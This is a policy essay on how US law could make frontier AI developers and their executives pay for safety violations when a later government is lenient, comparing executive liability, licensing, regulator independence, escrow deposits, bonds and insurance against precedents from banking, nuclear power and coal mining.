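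In a large laboratory, the executive may not have read the evaluation team's reports. The team might report a danger to its manager, who summarises it for a vice-president, who tells the chief executive that testing went well overall. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley certification rule. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the company's accounting fraud, and some testified against him. He said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

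To convict an executive of helping a customer commit a crime with a model, prosecutors would generally also have to prove that the executive intended the crime to succeed. FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies after officials had warned that some were illegal, but prosecutors dropped the charges four days into the trial. Executives of the advertising site Backpage were convicted because their staff had edited prostitution adverts to avoid detection. Selling the same model to criminals and everyone else looks more like FedEx's conduct than Backpage's.

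Lawmakers can reduce the problem by punishing a failure to take reasonable steps, as British regulators do. This is harder to justify in criminal law. Slabe notes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined crimes without a fault requirement to regulatory offences with modest penalties. A rule based on Park could probably support a short sentence for an AI executive, but not 20 years.

### Proposals for AI executives

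Most recent AI bills in Congress would penalise companies, not their executives. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow civil penalties of up to $20 million a day for companies that could not shut down their most advanced models, according to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The GUARD Act of October 2025 would create new crimes for companies whose AI products for minors solicit or produce sexual content, according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025) from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley.

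Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, went further after the Hugging Face attack. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so prosecutors would not need to prove recklessness. Murphy said executives could go to prison. The bill would also let state attorneys general bring cases, but a president could still pardon this federal crime. Hawley's position conflicts with that of the White House and much of his party, according to *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*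 (Roll Call, 2026).

The harshest proposal is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. People who violate its ban on superintelligent AI or its temporary pause on advanced AI development would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them. The ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Defence lawyers would argue at length about whether a particular model met that definition. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill in September 2026, it was unclear how much support it would receive, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

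Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed a state law to make AI companies criminally responsible when their chatbots take part in crimes (Nair, 2026, *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes*). Slabe proposes a new crime for companies whose AI systems cause serious harm, with a defence for those that can prove they took reasonable precautions. He would not apply it to executives, but he worked on Australian workplace laws under which a company's officers can face up to 25 years in prison if their negligence causes a death.

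The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains part of what a senior managers regime for AI would need. It requires a large developer's auditor to assess how well the company has chosen and empowered the senior staff responsible for its safety framework. It does not penalise those staff if they neglect the job. The bill also requires auditors to sign their reports, but its rules on safety reports do not require a signature from any of the developer's executives.

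### Which personal penalties could a lenient government undo?

| Penalty | Could a pardon undo it? | Could new officials undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal conviction | Yes, and the president need not wait for a trial | They can drop the case before a verdict |
| State conviction | Not a president's, but often a governor's | They can drop the case before a verdict |
| Civil fine | No | They can drop or settle the case, or fail to collect the money |
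| Recovery of pay by the SEC | No | Yes, by not suing or by exempting the executive |
| Recovery of pay by the company | No | No, but the company's board might not enforce it |
| Ban imposed by an agency | Usually not | Yes, by lifting the ban |
| Ban imposed by a court | Usually not | Only if a judge agrees |

A federal conviction is the form of liability most exposed to clemency, because a president can erase its consequences alone and at any time. This applies to responsible officers as much as to executives who lied. A president can also discourage prosecutions of responsible officers in advance. In May 2025, Trump issued an executive order that described crimes requiring no guilty state of mind as "generally disfavored".

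Industry bans survive clemency better than criminal penalties do. Michael Milken, a financier who pleaded guilty to securities violations in 1990, also accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. In 1998 he paid $47 million to settle claims that he had violated the ban. Trump pardoned him in 2020, but the pardon did not lift the ban.

A ban can be less secure if it depends on a conviction. In 2007 three executives of Purdue, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, pleaded guilty as responsible officers over the company's misleading marketing. The health department then barred them from federal health programmes for 12 years, although a court later ordered it to reconsider the length. The bans were based on the convictions, so a pardon might have removed their basis. Congress could avoid this risk by letting a regulator ban an AI executive for the conduct itself, with or without a criminal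 conviction.

That would leave the regulator free to change its mind. Congress could require a judge to approve any early end to a ban or to the monitoring duties in a deferred prosecution agreement. Forcing a regulator to seek the ban in the first place would be much harder.

### An executive who signs a false safety statement

Suppose the chief executive of the hypothetical developer tells the Commerce Department in a signed report that the company ran the required test, knowing it did not. The early release earns her a $10 million bonus.

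An executive who lies to a federal agency about whether a test took place faces up to five years in prison, but prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that she knew it had not. Suppose they have only a 10% chance of convicting her, and that she would give up $150 million to avoid a conviction and prison. Her expected loss is $15 million, which is enough to deter her if she would gain less than that from the lie. If she sees a 50% chance of a pardon, her expected loss falls to $7.5 million, and the lie becomes worth the risk if she would gain more than that.

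A civil case would be easier to prove. If an executive had a 40% chance of having to return her $10 million bonus, her expected loss would be only $4 million, so recovering her pay would not deter her by itself. If she also faced a ten-year ban from senior jobs in AI, where she earns $6 million a year more than she could elsewhere, she would stand to lose $70 million, and her expected loss would be $28 million.

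Losing her bonus and being banned for two and a half years would be enough to cancel out what she gained, so the ban does not have to last all ten years to deter her. But if she expected a new agency head to lift the ban after two years, her expected loss would be $8.8 million and she would still gain by lying.

A state could also require an executive to make the statement under penalty of perjury, and a president could not pardon a conviction under that state law. Early versions of California's SB 1047 would have required a senior executive to certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury, but legislators replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one before passing the bill, which the governor then vetoed.

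## Licences that can be withheld or revoked

Unlike a ban, which stops one executive from working in AI, a licensing law would restrict every frontier developer from the start, and a regulator would lift the restriction only for models that met certain conditions. Supporters hope safety would then depend less on whether a later government collects a fine.

### How a licence differs from other rules

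A licence is permission that a company needs before it acts and that a regulator can refuse, restrict or revoke. Several weaker rules also require a company to deal with the government or the public before it sells a product.

| Rule | What the company must do | Can officials stop it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | Publish information, such as a safety framework | No |
| Registration | Tell the government who it is and what it does | Not if the form is complete |
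| Certification | Have someone confirm that it meets a standard | Only if the law forbids acting without the certificate |
| Licence | Satisfy a regulator that it meets the conditions | Yes |

No US state licenses frontier models. The three state laws rely on disclosure and reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the FRONTIER Act would add federal registration. The Great American AI Act would require audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), but a developer would not need the auditor's permission to release a model.

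### What a licence would change for a developer

In the running example, the developer gains $500 million by skipping a required test, and the government must then discover the violation, sue and collect the penalty. Under a licensing law, the developer would have to show the regulator its test results before releasing the model. If officials did nothing, the model would stay off the market, whereas inaction benefits a developer that has already broken a rule. A president also could not pardon a refusal, because refusing a licence does not punish a crime.

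Licensing also reduces time inconsistency. A regulator decides on a licence while the danger is still ahead, so it has more reason to be strict than an official deciding whether to collect a fine for skipping a test when no harm resulted. But this applies only to the first decision. Once thousands of businesses depend on a model, revoking its licence is at least as unattractive as collecting a large fine.

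A licensing system still needs a penalty, because a developer might release a model without a licence. That violation would be much easier to prove than inadequate testing, and a model on public sale is hard to hide. If the chance of discovery rose from 80% to 100%, and the chance of collecting the fine after discovery stayed at 50%, the fine needed to deter the developer would fall from $1.25 billion to $1 billion. A court could also order the model off the market before the developer had earned much of the $500 million. A licence to train a model would be harder to enforce, since a company can train a model and use it internally without the public knowing.

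### Nuclear reactors and aircraft

The United States has licensed commercial nuclear reactors since the 1950s. A company that wants to build one today typically goes through these steps:

1. It gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a detailed analysis of how the reactor could fail and how the design would contain the damage.
2. The commission's engineers question the company, often for years, and publish their evaluation.
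3. People whom the reactor would affect can ask for a hearing.
4. The commission grants or refuses the licence.
5. Before loading fuel, the company must show that it has built what the licence describes.
6. Inspectors are stationed at the plant permanently, and the commission can order it to shut down.

In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because its operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner later paid a $1.25 million fine, but the plant's two reactors stayed closed for about two years or more, and the owner had to replace their electricity.

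The commission has also been lenient. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year, so that inspectors could look for cracks in the reactor's lid. The owner objected, and the commission let the plant run until February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that officials had delayed largely to spare the company money.

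Aircraft makers need the Federal Aviation Administration's approval for each design and for their production lines. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024, the agency limited Boeing to building 38 of these planes a month. The limit stayed in place until October 2025, nine months into a new presidency and well after prosecutors had agreed to drop the criminal case against Boeing. But the agency had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, which made its approval less reliable. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own tests would have the same weakness.

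### Wells Fargo's asset cap

Banks also need permission to operate. Before a new national bank can open in the United States, federal regulators review its managers, capital and business plan, and they examine the bank regularly after it opens. As a last resort they can close a bank, but closing one as large as HSBC would hurt so many customers that the threat is hard to believe. Regulators therefore need restrictions they would be willing to use.

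On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it had held at the end of 2017 until the bank improved its management and risk controls. The Fed was responding to the fake-accounts scandal and other compliance failures. It lifted the cap on June 3, 2025.

The bank paid about $3.2 billion in fines for the fake accounts, $185 million in 2016 and $3 billion in 2020. It paid another $4.7 billion, part of it compensation, in 2018 and 2022 for mistreating other borrowers and account holders.

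The cap almost certainly cost Wells Fargo more. Between the end of 2017 and early 2025, Bank of America's assets grew by about 47% and JPMorgan's by about 72%, while Wells Fargo's did not grow. If Wells Fargo had grown half as fast as Bank of America, it would have had about $450 billion more in assets by the end of that period, and about half that on average during it. Large US banks earn roughly 1% a year on their assets, so the lost profit would be about $17 billion, or about $34 billion if Wells Fargo had matched Bank of America's growth. These are rough estimates, since the scandal might have slowed the bank's growth anyway and the extra assets might have earned less than 1%.

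The bank also had a continuing reason to reform, because each month under the cap cost it money. It hired thousands of people to work on risk and controls, and when the cap ended it gave every full-time employee $2,000.

A regulator could similarly bar the invented AI developer from releasing any more capable model until it fixed its testing. Suppose this cost the developer $100 million a month. If the developer had a 40% chance of facing the restriction, the restriction would have to last 12.5 months to cancel out the $500 million gain. If the developer also saw a 50% chance that a lenient government would spare it, the restriction would have to last 25 months. A government that took office halfway through could lift the restriction, but the developer would not recover the months already lost.

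The Wells Fargo cap began in Donald Trump's first term and lasted through all of Joe Biden's. So a restriction can survive two changes of president, although this is a single case and the bank was unpopular with both parties. It helped that the president could not fire the Fed's governors at will.

### How a lenient government could undermine licensing

The simplest way for a lenient government to weaken a licensing system is to approve every application. Developers would then have no reason to run tests that the regulator did not ask for. This could be worse than forgiving a fine. If a developer skips a required test under a lenient government, a stricter one can usually still seek a federal penalty within five years. But if the lenient government licensed the release without the test, the developer may have broken no rule. The next government could try to revoke the licence, but federal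 law generally gives the holder notice and a chance to correct the problem first, unless the violation was wilful or public safety is at stake.

Licensing therefore depends heavily on who is in office when a developer applies, while a fine depends more on who is in office afterwards. A developer that expects a stricter regulator next year has a reason to apply sooner.

A government can also underfund the regulator. Without enough experts, the regulator would review applications slowly or superficially, and companies would press for superficial reviews. The closest thing the United States has to an AI regulator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth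 of its British counterpart's. The NRC's budget is over $900 million.

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. One lost the job in April 2026, within days of getting it, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and influence. Critics worry that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry.

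### Can Congress protect a regulator from the president?

Congress has often tried to protect regulators by limiting the reasons for which a president can fire them. For FTC members, the law lists "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without alleging any of these. The administration told her only that her service was inconsistent with its priorities, as NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports.

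On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect such officials from dismissal. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" and that the president must therefore control it. The Court had already struck down similar protections for the heads of two financial regulators in 2020 and 2021, according to Ballotpedia.

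The new ruling applies to the heads of any agency that exercises executive power, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*. An AI regulator that granted licences and punished violations would almost certainly be such an agency. Congress could still give its head a fixed term and require the Senate to confirm a successor, but a president could fire a head who refused a licence and install an acting replacement until then. Even before the ruling, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025.

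Roberts made an exception for the Federal Reserve, NPR reports. In a separate decision the same day, the Court ruled that the administration had failed to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, argue her case when Trump tried to fire her. Bomboy (2026) calls that ruling narrow in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The Wells Fargo cap is an awkward precedent for AI because the regulator that kept it in place for seven years has a protection that Congress probably cannot give to an AI regulator. Moving AI licensing into the Fed probably would not solve this, since testing AI models has little to do with running a central bank.

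### The order that Trump did not sign

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding ways to attack computer systems that the company withheld it from general release. The administration then drafted an executive order on vetting such models. Under the draft, developers could choose to share them with the government for up to 90 days before release. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft expressly ruled out licences, required approval and penalties.

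Trump was due to sign the order on May 21. Hours before the ceremony, David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, conveyed the industry's objections by phone, and Trump called off the signing. He said the order "gets in the way of — you know, we're leading China".

On June 2 he signed a weaker version. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the review period fell from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14. The Treasury and two security agencies were to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order again rules out mandatory licensing, as Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes.

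The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord also states that turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time.

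A voluntary review and a voluntary accord have therefore replaced the abandoned order, and neither lets an official refuse a release. But ten days after signing the June order, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. Developers are left to guess what the government will object to, whereas a licence would at least set out the conditions in advance.

### Proposals for licensing and blocking

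In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a licensing system that September. Most of the more recent proposals in Congress would instead let the government block models.

The most important example may be a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would have to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should test the models.

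The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders work in much the same way.

A lenient government can neutralise a power to block much more easily than a licensing requirement. With only a power to block, the model goes on sale if officials do nothing, and they do not have to sign or explain anything. Under a licensing law, even the most lenient official would have to sign an approval before the model could be sold.

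### Objections to licensing

Critics argue that licensing protects large companies from competition, because they can afford the lawyers and tests. Sacks has called Anthropic's safety advocacy "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". A law could exempt any model that cost less than, say, $1 billion to develop, which would spare nearly all start-ups. But as Lee and colleagues point out, a threshold based on cost misses dangerous models that are cheap to develop. A threshold based on what a model can do would catch them, but developers would have to test every model that might qualify.

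Approval may also be slow. The owner of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build two reactors in 2008 and did not receive a licence until 2012. An AI model would be obsolete after a wait that long. A 30- or 90-day limit on the review is more realistic, and the delay would cost developers less than it seems to. Much of the $500 million in the running example comes from beating a rival to market, and the rival would have to wait for a licence too. Foreign competitors that face no such review would not have to wait, which is why the argument about China has been so effective.

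Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to license. Once a developer has published the weights, revoking the licence does not remove the copies, so the regulator has only one chance to get the decision right. A cautious regulator might refuse nearly every powerful open model, including ones that independent researchers need. An American licence would also do little about dangerous weights published abroad.

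Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that an administration could also delay the licence of a company it disliked, and a few months' delay could cost the company more than a fine.

### Making lax approval harder

Precise criteria would help with both favouritism and leniency. If the law requires only that a model be "safe", officials can defend almost any decision. The law could instead require that, before a licence is granted, an independent tester check the model for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and the developer add safeguards against each one found. The tests would need frequent updating, so Congress would have to let experts decide their content while requiring by law that models pass them.

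The law could also require the regulator to publish its reasons, with dangerous details removed. A stronger version would require the regulator's technical staff to publish their findings before its head decides, so that everyone would know if the head overruled them.

Congress should also decide what happens when the regulator misses the deadline for ruling on an application. If applications succeed automatically after 90 days, a government can approve every model by leaving the agency without staff. If they fail automatically, an unstaffed agency would stop releases, and the industry would lobby for a properly funded regulator. Renewals need a separate rule, because under general federal law an old licence usually remains in force while the agency considers a timely application for a new one.

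Guaranteed funding is less reliable than it looks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can draw money from the Federal Reserve without an annual budget from Congress, but in February 2025 Vought declined to request the next instalment.

Courts can correct a bad decision only if someone brings a case. A company will sue if it loses a licence but not if it gets one too easily, and in Stan's account of the Senate draft, only companies have a right to challenge a decision. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court threw out Texas's challenge to a licence for storing nuclear waste in the state because Texas had not been a formal party to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proceedings. An AI law would have to specify who else may contest an approval and whether the model can stay on sale during the case. If sales continue, the lawsuit may outlast the model's commercial life. If they stop,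 rivals will have a reason to fund lawsuits against each other's releases.

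## Money posted in advance

A law could also require a developer to deposit money before it releases a model, which it would lose if it broke a safety rule. This is a kind of financial assurance, which is money, a bond or insurance that a company secures before it starts something risky, to cover later penalties or harm. Mining companies and nuclear plants already have to provide it. No US law appears to require it of frontier developers.

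### Four forms of financial assurance

| Form | Who holds the money | What releases it | Who is paid | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | A neutral third party, usually a bank | An event named in the agreement | Whoever the agreement names, or the developer if the event never happens | The developer |
| Surety bond | A surety, usually an insurance company, which promises to pay | The developer's failure to do what it promised | Usually the agency that required the bond | The developer, because the surety can demand the money back from it |
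| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | A claim for which the developer is legally liable | The people harmed | Mostly the insurer |
| Industry pool | The pool, or its members until an accident happens | An accident at any member company | The people harmed | All the members |

A developer that forfeits an escrow account loses its own money. If an insurer pays instead, the developer has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to counter this by inspecting their customers, making them pay part of each claim and charging the riskier ones more. Insurance is a good way to compensate victims, but escrow or a surety bond is better for a penalty meant to hurt the developer.

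### Why it helps to pay first

When a company owes money, a lenient official can often help it by doing nothing. If a bank already holds the money and has instructions to pay it out, the payment goes ahead unless the official acts. To stop it, the official would have to either persuade the bank to return the money or block a payment that other people are expecting, and those people could sue.

Toyota's customers lost about $42 million in refunds when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau cancelled its order against the company's lending arm. If the bureau had made Toyota put that money in a trust for its customers at the outset, it could not have released the company from paying simply by ending the order.

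Officials could still be lenient when developers pay in advance. They might excuse a developer from posting a deposit for its next model, or refuse to confirm that it had broken the rule. But if these routes gave the hypothetical developer a 10% chance of keeping its money, compared with a 50% chance of forgiveness for an ordinary fine, the sum needed to deter it would fall from $2.5 billion to about $1.4 billion.

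### A deposit that a pardon cannot return

Making developers pay a federal court or agency in advance may not be enough to protect a penalty from clemency. A pardon rarely recovers a fine that a company has already paid, but a deposit in a federal court's account could be one of the easiest penalties for a president to return.

A safer design follows in four steps:

1. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Knote v. United States*, a full pardon returns money that a court or federal official still holds, but not money that has reached the Treasury. This is settled law, although judges disagree about people whose appeals were unfinished when they were pardoned.
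2. Money that already belongs to someone else stays with them. This is settled, and *Knote* gives the example of a person who bought the offender's property at a court-ordered sale.
3. A pardon does not cancel a civil debt. This is also settled.
4. So if a defined event, and not a conviction, transfers the deposit to victims, a state or a trust, a later pardon should not be able to return it. This is an inference from the rules on ownership and civil debts. No court appears to have ruled on such a deposit.

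The transfer of ownership is essential. A note in the U.S. Supreme Court's reports cites a Pennsylvania case in which a pardon cancelled a fine even though it was payable to a county. Naming a recipient other than the federal government is therefore not enough if the money has not yet been transferred.

The disagreement over unfinished appeals concerns people convicted over the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. John Sullivan had forfeited $62,813.76 that he earned by selling footage of the attack, and President Trump pardoned him while his appeal was pending. Prosecutors agreed to return the money, arguing that the US Marshals Service still had custody of it in practice, although it was in a Treasury deposit account. In *United States of America v. John Earle Sullivan* (2025), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to return it because Congress had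 not authorised the payment.

Other judges in the same court have ordered refunds. Law & Crime reports that one told the government to repay $2,270 to Yvonne St Cyr, another pardoned defendant, because her case was on appeal when the pardon came. *Federal Judge Approves Refunds for Jan. 6 Couple Pardoned by Trump* (Lord, 2025) reports that a second judge reversed his own earlier ruling that December and allowed refunds to a couple. A convicted company that pays promptly and then appeals may still get its money back if a pardon arrives while the appeal is pending. A deposit that does not depend on a conviction should avoid this problem.

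In Sullivan's case, the government and the defendant both wanted the money returned, and only the judge resisted. A private trustee would resist more reliably, since trustees have a legal duty to defend the money for its intended recipients. If a skipped test had harmed nobody, the law would need to name a recipient other than victims, such as a state or a trust that pays for safety testing.

The developer must also be able to dispute that the event happened. The law could transfer the money first and let the developer sue to get it back, but a court might insist on a hearing beforehand. If so, the money would still belong to the developer during the hearing, and it would be important for the deposit to secure a civil penalty, not a criminal fine.

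### Coal mines

US coal companies must post financial assurances to cover the cost of restoring land before they mine it. *GAO Recommends Eliminating Coal Mine Operators' Self-Bonding* (Environmental Protection, 2018) reports that state and federal agencies held about $10.2 billion in these assurances. Surety companies guaranteed 76% of the total, according to IEEFA, an energy research group.

Another 12% were "self-bonds", in which a company guarantees the cost on the strength of its own finances and puts up no collateral. In *Financial Assurances for Reclamation* (2017), the GAO, Congress's auditor, compared surface coal mining with several other industries, including oil and gas, other mining, and wind and solar power. Only surface coal mining allowed self-bonds.

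Between August 2015 and April 2016, the three largest US coal companies (Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy) filed for bankruptcy. They had pledged $2.3 billion in self-bonds, according to WORC, a campaign group that wanted to abolish self-bonding. Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines’ Self-Bonding* (2016) puts the figure at about $3.6 billion, based on the companies' securities filings.

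Wyoming had to negotiate for whatever it could get. According to slides from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, Alpha promised $67 million toward $411 million in liabilities, Arch $75 million toward $486 million, and Peabody $127 million toward $790 million. Together, these promises covered about 16% of the companies' liabilities.

Regulators could have demanded proper bonds earlier. But during the crisis they were reluctant to do so because they feared worsening the companies' finances, according to Mining Technology. This is another example of time inconsistency, since the state was least willing to insist on real security when it most needed it. The largest companies later recovered, so the public never found out how much of the cleanup the self-bonds would have covered if those companies had closed for good.

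An AI law that let developers guarantee their own penalties would have the same flaw. Even a very rich developer should have to give the money to someone else, because a later government could still decide not to collect it.

### Nuclear reactors and oil spills

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines compulsory insurance with an industry pool. Owners of large reactors must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme share the excess. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), there are 95 such reactors, and their owners can be charged up to $158 million for each one. With the insurance, that makes $15.5 billion available, and a 5% surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion.

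The industry's liability ends there. If the damage is greater, Congress decides whether to provide more, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains.

Only the first $500 million is secured in advance in the usual sense. Reactor owners pay into the second layer after an accident, so about 97% of the $15.5 billion is a promise to pay. That promise is more reliable than a coal company's self-bond because many owners share it, so one bankruptcy would not eliminate it. But the pool has never had to use this layer, and a government could face pressure to excuse struggling owners from paying.

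Frontier AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. Five developers paying $158 million each would raise only $790 million. To match the nuclear industry's second layer, each would have to promise about $3 billion.

The United States also has an Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which Congress financed mainly with a tax on each barrel of oil, at first five cents and later nine. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that national funds like this create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance. A careful company pays the same tax per barrel as a careless one, so the fund helps victims without rewarding safety. Trout considers it reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

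The 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill showed that the required sum can be far smaller than the cost of a disaster. Federal law required offshore operators to prove that they could pay for a spill, but only up to $150 million. Under pressure from the White House, BP agreed to put $20 billion into a trust for claims, and the spill eventually cost it more than $60 billion. BP could afford this, but a smaller operator might have gone bankrupt.

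Private companies sometimes enforce insurance requirements. Nearly all major oil terminals turn away tankers without liability insurance, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. When tankers carrying Iranian oil lost their insurance, they could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Cloud companies could similarly refuse to run uninsured AI models. This would work less well when the developer owns the cloud company, as Google does.

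### How large a deposit would the developer need?

Like the fine in the running example, the deposit would have to be $1.25 billion if the developer had a 40% chance of losing it. If the trigger were so clear that the developer lost its deposit every time a violation was discovered, that chance would rise to 80% and $625 million would be enough.

As long as the developer obeyed the rule, it would lose only the use of the money. Suppose the bank invests the deposit in government debt at 4% interest and pays the interest to the developer, but the developer could have earned 10% by investing the money in its own business. A deposit of $1.25 billion then costs the developer 6%, or $75 million a year, which is 0.25% of its $30 billion in revenue. The smaller deposit costs $37.5 million a year.

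One deposit should not cover an unlimited number of violations. If the developer skipped tests on three models, it could gain $1.5 billion and lose at most $1.25 billion. The law could require a separate deposit for each major model. The money would also have to stay in escrow long enough after release for a violation to come to light, perhaps three years.

The trigger should be something an outsider can check without deciding whether anyone was reckless. To detect a skipped test, a bank could check whether the model is on sale and whether an independent tester has filed its report. The tester should send the report directly to the bank so the developer cannot forge or withhold it. This would catch a missing test but not a superficial one. A concealed incident would be harder still to handle this way, because a court or arbitrator would first have to establish what happened.

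An objective trigger also protects developers. If a cabinet secretary could declare a deposit forfeit, an administration could use that power against a company it disliked. Choosing the testers requires similar care, because a lenient government could approve testers that pass every model.

### Insurance for AI developers

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London now back policies against chatbot errors, according to Weil (2026) in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that other insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies.

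Insurance is less likely to cover catastrophes. Trout's 2025 article finds it "all but guaranteed" that existing policies exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer that is well insured against a chatbot's bad advice could still have no cover for a cyberattack on the power grid.

Trout proposes that Congress require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance for specific catastrophes. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects a few of them to offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expects the market to fail beyond about $500 million of cover.

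Trout's solution is to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force existing insurers to cover them jointly. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so they have a reason to watch each other and share safety research. Trout works for a company that helps insurers assess AI risks and would probably benefit from such a law, but most of the examples he cites of insurers improving safety involve mutuals.

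Trout would also ban "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A developer insured this way would be much like a coal company that issued a self-bond. He thinks the largest technology companies could survive a $20 billion bill, so the judgment-proof problem is not the main reason to make them buy insurance. He hopes an outside insurer would correct other failings, such as overconfidence and the pressure to beat rivals.

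Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants insurers to replace the auditors in the FRONTIER Act. An auditor that depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, whereas an insurer loses money if it underestimates the danger. The insurer could also demand changes before renewing a policy each year. But Weil accepts that this works only for losses an insurer could pay. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer, it has little more reason than an auditor to worry about it.

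A third proposal uses catastrophe bonds, which insurers already sell to investors to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) explains how they might work:

1. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors a yearly return, which is higher if independent assessors think its safety practices are poor.
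3. If a defined AI catastrophe happens, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it.
4. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends.

The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand another four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, they could together secure $350 million to $500 million. For $1.25 billion, the hypothetical developer would pay $125 million to $175 million a year, compared with $75 million for its own deposit.

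A catastrophe bond brings in investors' money, which helps victims if the developer is bankrupt. It works less well as a punishment because the investors bear the loss. The developer has a reason to be careful only if its yearly payment depends on its safety practices.

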